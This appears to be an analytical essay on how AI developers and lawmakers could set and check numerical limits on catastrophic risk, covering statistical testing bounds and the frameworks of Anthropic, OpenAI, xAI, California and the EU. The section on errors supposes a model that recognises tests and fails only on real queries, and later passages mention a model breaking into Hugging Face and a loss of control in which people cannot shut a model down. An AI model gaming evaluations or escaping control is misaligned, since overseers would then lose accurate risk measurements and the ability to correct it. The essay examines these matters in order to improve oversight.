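A clean test can limit average loss or CVaR only if there is a known maximum loss, M. After n queries without any loss, the tester can say with 95% confidence that:

average loss ≤ 3M/n

CVaR ≤ M × min(1, 3/(n(1 − α)))

The table shows what a million queries without a loss can prove.

| Measure, per query | Maximum loss of $1 million | Maximum loss of $1 billion |
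|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | At most 3 in 1 million | At most 3 in 1 million |
| Average loss | At most $3 | At most $3,000 |
| CVaR at α = 0.99 | At most $300 | At most $300,000 |
| CVaR at α = 0.9999 | At most $30,000 | At most $30 million |
| Worst case | $1 million | $1 billion |

We learn nothing new about the worst case from the test, because a clean record cannot rule out a single larger loss. An engineer can establish the worst case only by other means, such as inspecting the payment server that enforces the maximum.

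When each level of severity has its own cap, the stricter caps for larger losses take more data to test. The four invented caps described earlier ran from 1 in 1,000 for any loss to 1 in a billion for losses above a million dollars. Showing that they are met would take about 3,000, 300,000, 30 million and 3 billion queries, respectively, without a loss above the relevant threshold. A single test of about 3 billion queries could cover all four.

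Chatrath and colleagues describe how a company could add a CVaR limit to its required success rate. The company must set the loss scores, the tail level and the limit before looking at the test results. It then resamples the test cases many times, recalculates CVaR each time and uses a high value from the results as an upper bound. At α = 0.99, the estimate depends mainly on the worst 1% of cases, which is about four of the 375 in the clinical test. If there are too few such cases for a precise bound, the company should report "insufficient evidence" and may not relax the limit.

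This rule is sensible, but resampling cannot produce a loss that never appeared in the test. System B would probably complete a million queries without a failure, and the upper bound on its CVaR would then be zero dollars at any tail level. At α = 0.9999, the tail would still contain 100 cases, so counting them wouldn't reveal the problem. For rare disasters, the bound based on a maximum loss is safer, although it is much higher.

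### Errors that more samples cannot cure

All these calculations assume that the test queries resemble real use. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 1,000 requests to delete files and never on anything else. If such requests make up 0.1% of the test, the measured failure rate is 1 in a million. If they later make up 5% of users' requests, the failure rate rises fiftyfold, and a larger test with the original mix would not have predicted the increase. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

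Chatrath and colleagues would test the agent again after any material change to its model, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. If only the required success rate or the cost of human review changes, the company can redo the calculation with the recorded results.

Imperfect judges are another source of error. If a judge misses 20% of failures at random, the bound from a test of n queries with no detected failures loosens to 3.75/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of queries will reveal it. False alarms also become a problem when failures are rare. In a test of 300 million queries, System B would destroy about three databases. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless results would add about 300,000 false alarms, and a person would have to separate the three real failures from them.

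False alarms could also inflate the results for 10,000 repeated answers. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of queries would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any. The judge that Angell and colleagues used probably did better, since only 17.9% of queries to Olmo-3-7B produced a flagged answer. But the researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and the false-alarm rate may differ between models.

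A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 real queries but never fails in a test it recognises, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate is then 1 in 100,000, and more testing makes the tester more certain of the wrong figure. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, probably makes tests harder to recognise. Checking real traffic after release can also expose the difference, and at this failure rate a few thousand conversations would be enough. But that check comes too late for a failure that could kill thousands of people, because the first such failure in real traffic could cause those deaths.

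## Which risk limits do AI companies and lawmakers use now?

Current AI frameworks and laws contain hardly any numerical limits on catastrophic risk, partly because nobody could confirm a strict one by testing. Most describe a severe harm and require the developer to keep it unlikely. In a chance constraint, this sets the size of the loss, c, but not the permitted probability, δ. Some companies also weigh risks against benefits, which is closer to a limit on expected cost. None of the rules below limits CVaR.

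### Capability thresholds stand in for risk limits

Most companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger new safeguards, rather than direct limits on risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of policies from twelve developers, lists these thresholds among the elements the policies share. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then finding the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

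A threshold of this kind lets developers avoid the hardest estimates. The risk from misuse depends on how many people try, how often they get past the safeguards, and how much the model improves their chance of success. If the model cannot help them at all, it adds no risk, whatever the other two factors are. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer rely on this argument and has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

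Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* that a limit on risk is more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk limits, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Campos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also start from a tolerable level of risk. They use it to derive pairs of conditions, each of which requires a model with a certain capability to have safeguards of a certain strength.

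Suppose people make ten attempts a year to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and society tolerates one success in 1,000 years. If the model gives each attempt a 1 in 100 chance of success, the safeguards must stop 99% of attempts. If a new model raises that chance to 1 in 20, the safeguards must stop 99.8%. If attempts on the first model instead rise from 10 to 100 a year, its safeguards must stop 99.9%, but a capability threshold would not reflect that increase in risk because the model's capabilities have not changed.

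A company can also misjudge what its model can do. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If safeguards apply only above a capability threshold, a model wrongly judged to be below it will not have them.

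Some thresholds are hard even to define. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain in effective computing power would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised this threshold twice between February and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

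In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

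A model can also cross a threshold without exceeding a risk limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's policy, now at version 3.4, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about each kind of threat. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". For models that could replace rare experts in designing new weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams, and the relevant harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

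The implied measure is an increase in the probability of a catastrophe, but "significantly" could refer to a ratio or a difference. Doubling a yearly chance of 1 in a billion adds a risk of only 1 in a billion. Raising a yearly chance of 1 in 100 by a tenth is a smaller increase as a ratio, but it adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, a million times as much. A limit on the difference therefore controls harm better. Anthropic acknowledges the wider problem that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

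These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if its competitors do not. Its firm promises are more modest, such as keeping its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk.

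Weighing risks against benefits is a form of expected-cost reasoning. British nuclear regulators also compare costs and benefits, but only when each person's risk is below a set limit. Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify any risk.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came closer to an absolute limit. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, although a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if competitors did not meet similar ones. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause.

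### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" risk

OpenAI uses two capability levels for its models, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with Critical capability could open up new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The same requirement applies to a Critical model during development.

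OpenAI evaluates the likelihood of severe harm with its safeguards in place, so the implied measure is again the probability of a loss above a set size. But its Preparedness Framework gives no figure for that probability, so a chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in a million could both count as sufficiently minimized. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the standard "super vague" and notes that the same words could apply to any dangerous capability.

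In September 2026 OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model, Astra, that can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, with little human direction. By then the company had announced that it was rewriting its risk framework, most of which dated from 2023. New monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. OpenAI's willingness to pay this implies that it values the reduction in risk at least that much, but we can't tell from this how much risk remains.

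Later that month OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but admits that making this as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

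*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. A separate employee looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

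The veto works like a worst-case rule over the reviewers' estimates. When reviewers disagree about the probability of a disaster, the run goes ahead only if the most pessimistic reviewer finds the risk acceptable. This gives some protection against one overconfident reviewer, but less if all the reviewers rely on the same evidence. The reviewers still have to decide what "acceptably safe" means.

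### xAI's numerical rates

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish numbers in 2025. Its *Risk Management Framework* allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The model also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, which measures whether a model will contradict what it believes when under pressure.

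Both of xAI's limits capped the probability of failure, and both were very loose. If each attempt at a restricted query had an independent 5% chance of success, a person would have about a 50% chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 60. This cap also counted every answer equally, whether it contained a textbook fact or full instructions for a weapon. A model could have lied 49% of the time on the dishonesty test and still passed. xAI did not derive either limit from an acceptable level of harm.

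xAI's framework no longer states a maximum failure rate. The company issued a version in December 2025 to comply with California's new law (xAI, 2025) and replaced it in June 2026 (xAI, 2026). Under the June version, xAI considers the "scale and probability of harm", adds a safety margin and reviews the risk tiers for each category, but the document does not list those tiers. xAI concedes that probabilities are difficult to predict for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

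xAI's new approach is better in one respect, because it considers the size of the harm as well as the frequency of failures, but it is harder to check. An outsider could have tested the 1 in 20 limit with about 60 restricted queries, since 60 refusals in a row would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%. xAI has not published the tiers it now uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable, so outsiders cannot test whether those judgments are correct.

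### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe as an incident in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The law's only requirement about probability is that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

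SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities and which thresholds they use, and then to follow it. It does not cap the risk itself, so a developer that honestly discloses a high risk does not violate it simply because the risk is high.

The legal definition also differs from the companies' own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and covers California's definition in a separate document. Two statements that catastrophic risk is low can refer to different events. For example, an accident that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but not Anthropic's.

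The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, applies this idea in Measure 4.1. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must state in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must include a safety margin.

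Measure 4.1 is closer to a limit than SB 53 is, because the company commits not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. But each company chooses its own tiers, so two companies could accept very different risks and both comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for both jurisdictions and calls the risks that either law covers "systemic". Williams and Freund report that the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for these laws, which helps explain why the laws rely on thresholds that companies set.

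| Framework or law | Harm or failure | Standard | Closest risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Global catastrophe | Strong argument that it does not become significantly more likely, and benefits that justify the risk | Increase in probability, and expected cost |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | Probability, with no number |
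| Google, 2026 | Severe harm | Safeguards once a model reaches a critical capability | Capability threshold |
| xAI, 2025 | Answers to restricted queries, and dishonest answers | Fewer than 1 in 20, and fewer than 1 in 2 | Probability of failure per test query |
| xAI, 2026 | Severe or systemic harm | Acceptable with a safety margin | Probability and severity, with no number |
| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | Systemic risks | Within the company's own tiers, with a safety margin | Mainly capability thresholds |
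| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Publish a framework and follow it | Size of the loss, with no limit on probability |

### Absolute and marginal risk

Anyone setting a numerical limit would still have to state whether it applies to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk with a system in use, while marginal risk is what the system adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world where rival models are available.

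Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise on absolute risk because of a collective-action problem, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident would be 0.1% if everyone used a careful developer's model and 1% if everyone used a careless rival's. If the two split the market equally, the chance is about 0.55%. If the careful developer withdrew because 0.1% exceeded its limit, and all its customers moved to the rival, the chance would rise to 1%.

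The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so if a poorly safeguarded model is already available, keeping a safer one on the market does little to prevent an attack. The argument also assumes that a pause would not change what others do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and could have prompted governments or competitors to act. Even so, they largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, partly because they had doubted the company would ever pause.

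Williams and Freund also describe a bad incentive in the old policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had done so. With the escape clause, it would also have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk. Williams and Freund would rather have a company admit openly that it is proceeding despite a high risk. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that the company had always been able to revise them.

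The main objection to marginal limits is that the baseline rises over time. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by up to 10% compared with the models already available. If the chance starts at 0.1% and each release uses its full allowance, it reaches 0.26% after ten releases and 1.1% after 25, without any developer breaking the rule.

Marginal risks also do not add up to the total risk. Suppose an attacker needs only one capable model, and five developers offer equally capable ones. The yearly chance of an attack is 1% if any of the five models is available and 0.1% if none is. Withdrawing one model would leave the chance at 1%, so each developer's marginal risk is zero, even though the five models together add 0.9 percentage points. A regulator therefore cannot divide a limit on total risk into limits on each developer's marginal risk.

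A fixed baseline would stop the drift. Anthropic suggests one in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which compares a team using the model with a team in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model. But a fixed baseline alone would not solve the collective-action problem, because the careful developer's model could still exceed the limit while a rival ignored that limit.

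Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. None of these rules limits the total risk, though they make a high total harder to hide.

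Two further commitments depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will reduce risk overall by at least as much as they do. Neither commitment applies in a close race with careless rivals, the case that worries Anthropic most.

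### Building a risk estimate from its parts

A numerical limit would be little use without a way to estimate the risk. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for quantitative risk modelling and applied it to cyberattacks. Its researchers divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models that simulate experts link these factors to the scores of the AI being assessed on standard tests. A computer simulation then combines the estimates and their uncertainty.

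An invented example shows how such a model produces a number. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year. Each attack has a 5% chance of success, and a successful one costs 4 million dollars:

100 × 2 × 0.05 × $4 million = $40 million a year

With a new AI model, each group attempts three attacks a year and the chance of success rises to 7.5%:

100 × 3 × 0.075 × $4 million = $90 million a year

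The marginal risk is therefore 50 million dollars a year in expected losses. In the model, the number of attacks and their chance of success both rise by half, so preventing either increase would reduce the risk equally. An operator could, for instance, limit the number of attacks by closing suspicious accounts, or lower their chance of success by giving defenders better tools.

The uncertainty is large because errors in the factors multiply. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four factors is between one third and three times their estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total loss runs from one ninth to nine times the central estimate, or from $10 million to $810 million.

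This uncertainty also affects the choice of risk measure. The central estimate of 90 million dollars a year is well below a limit of 200 million. But the average over all the possible values is about 220 million, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. A regulator who limits expected cost should use the average, so the system would fail. If the rule instead required 95% confidence that the true loss was below the limit, the figure to compare with the limit would be 810 million.

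Cyberattacks are also a comparatively easy case because experts can learn from past attacks. They would have far fewer past events to learn from for a biological attack or a model that escapes human control. The link between test scores and real attacks is also uncertain, since a model that solves isolated security puzzles may not be equally useful to a criminal group.

### Checking a claim that risk is low

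Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers and uses more than one measure. It describes the "expected harm" from known misalignment (goals or habits that a model's developers did not intend) as low. It describes unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive as "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

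The second and third claims resemble the first two factors in Srivastava's chain, the probability of a failure and the probability that harm follows. If "very unlikely" meant 1% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of severe misalignment that the safeguards did not contain would be 0.4%. If "very unlikely" meant 5%, the chance would be 2%. A reader who would accept at most a 1% chance would accept the first figure and reject the second, although both fit the same words.

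METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

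The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement. Suppose an assessment method gives a low-risk result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts with even odds should be only 60% confident that the risk is low after a low-risk result. To be useful, an assessment must be likely to give a different result when the risk is high.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also stops working as models improve. Anthropic expects this, and under its policy it can rely on that simple argument at first but needs more evidence about monitoring and behaviour later. It announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, which suggests that the simple argument may not work for much longer.

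METR's reviews depend on Anthropic's cooperation too. For the November review, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the removed material affected METR's findings. This is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary review, but a regulator deciding whether a company may deploy a model would need access that the company could not withdraw.

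### False precision

Critics of numerical limits worry that a figure such as 1 in 100,000 implies too much precision, when risk estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A developer could also choose its assumptions to get the result it wants. In the cyberattack example, lowering each of the four factors by a fifth, which is well within the uncertainty, would cut the estimated loss from $90 million to $37 million.

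The companies' experience partly supports this objection. xAI's limits were precise but had little connection to real harm. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer so that the company would test its models well before they reached a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

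A risk limit can be exact even if nobody can measure the risk exactly, because the limit is a choice about how much risk to accept. The risk estimate can be a range, and the rule can require the upper end of that range to meet the limit. A developer with poor evidence would then have a wide range and probably fail, which gives it a reason to collect better evidence. Vague evidence is less of a disadvantage under a standard such as "sufficiently minimized".

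Describing a risk in words does not remove the uncertainty either. Two reviewers can both call a risk low when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000, and neither will notice that they disagree. If they write down numbers, they can compare their reasons, and others can later check how accurate their estimates were for more common events. For example, a reviewer who gives each of 50 kinds of incident a 10% chance should expect about five of them to happen.

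Any risk estimate should also come with a list of the safeguards and uses it assumes, and be revised when they change. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, rejects the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. Engineers' risk estimates for a nuclear plant also depend on how people run it, and regulators still set numerical limits.

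The reply succeeds for the limit but only partly for the estimate. If the range for a catastrophic risk runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, a regulator applying the upper-end rule with a limit of 1 in a million would refuse the model, and probably every other advanced model. A regulator who adopted the rule today would have to accept this or combine the number with requirements that do not depend on it, such as an independent safeguard on dangerous actions.

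### Who should set the limit

Companies now make most decisions about AI risk limits. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's latest update, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

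Companies know their systems best and can respond quickly to new dangers. But they earn money from deployment, while people who have never used their products would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe. A company's leaders may sincerely believe that their models do more good than harm and still accept more risk than the public would. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

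The companies want governments to do more. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to harmonise their rules for AI laboratories and strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

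Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits, and Levy and Perl also assign the choice to a public authority. A regulator can employ specialists, demand confidential evidence and apply one limit to every developer, so that developers can't gain an advantage by being less careful than their competitors. But a regulator can be too close to the industry it oversees, especially if most of the experts have worked there. Technical expertise also gives a regulator no special authority on questions of values, such as how many deaths to risk in exchange for faster medical research.

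One argument for involving parliaments is that they can debate an acceptable level of risk in public, and voters can remove their members. In the United Kingdom, *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report from November 2026, lists missing risk thresholds first among ten gaps.

Legislation can set risk limits more easily than capability thresholds, because the usual objection that it is too slow for AI applies less to them. Anthropic has had to keep revising its threshold for automated research as its understanding of the technology changed, but a society that accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster has no reason to change that number when a better model appears. A parliament could therefore set the acceptable probability for each level of severity, while a regulator turned those limits into thresholds and tests, which it would update as needed. Companies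 would supply the evidence, and the regulator would decide whether it was good enough.

A national limit would not bind developers in other countries, and people there could still suffer from a catastrophe without having had any say in the risk. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Countries could probably agree more easily on a few severe harms and the maximum probability of each than on detailed technical rules, but even the laws now in force in California and the European Union do not state such a probability.
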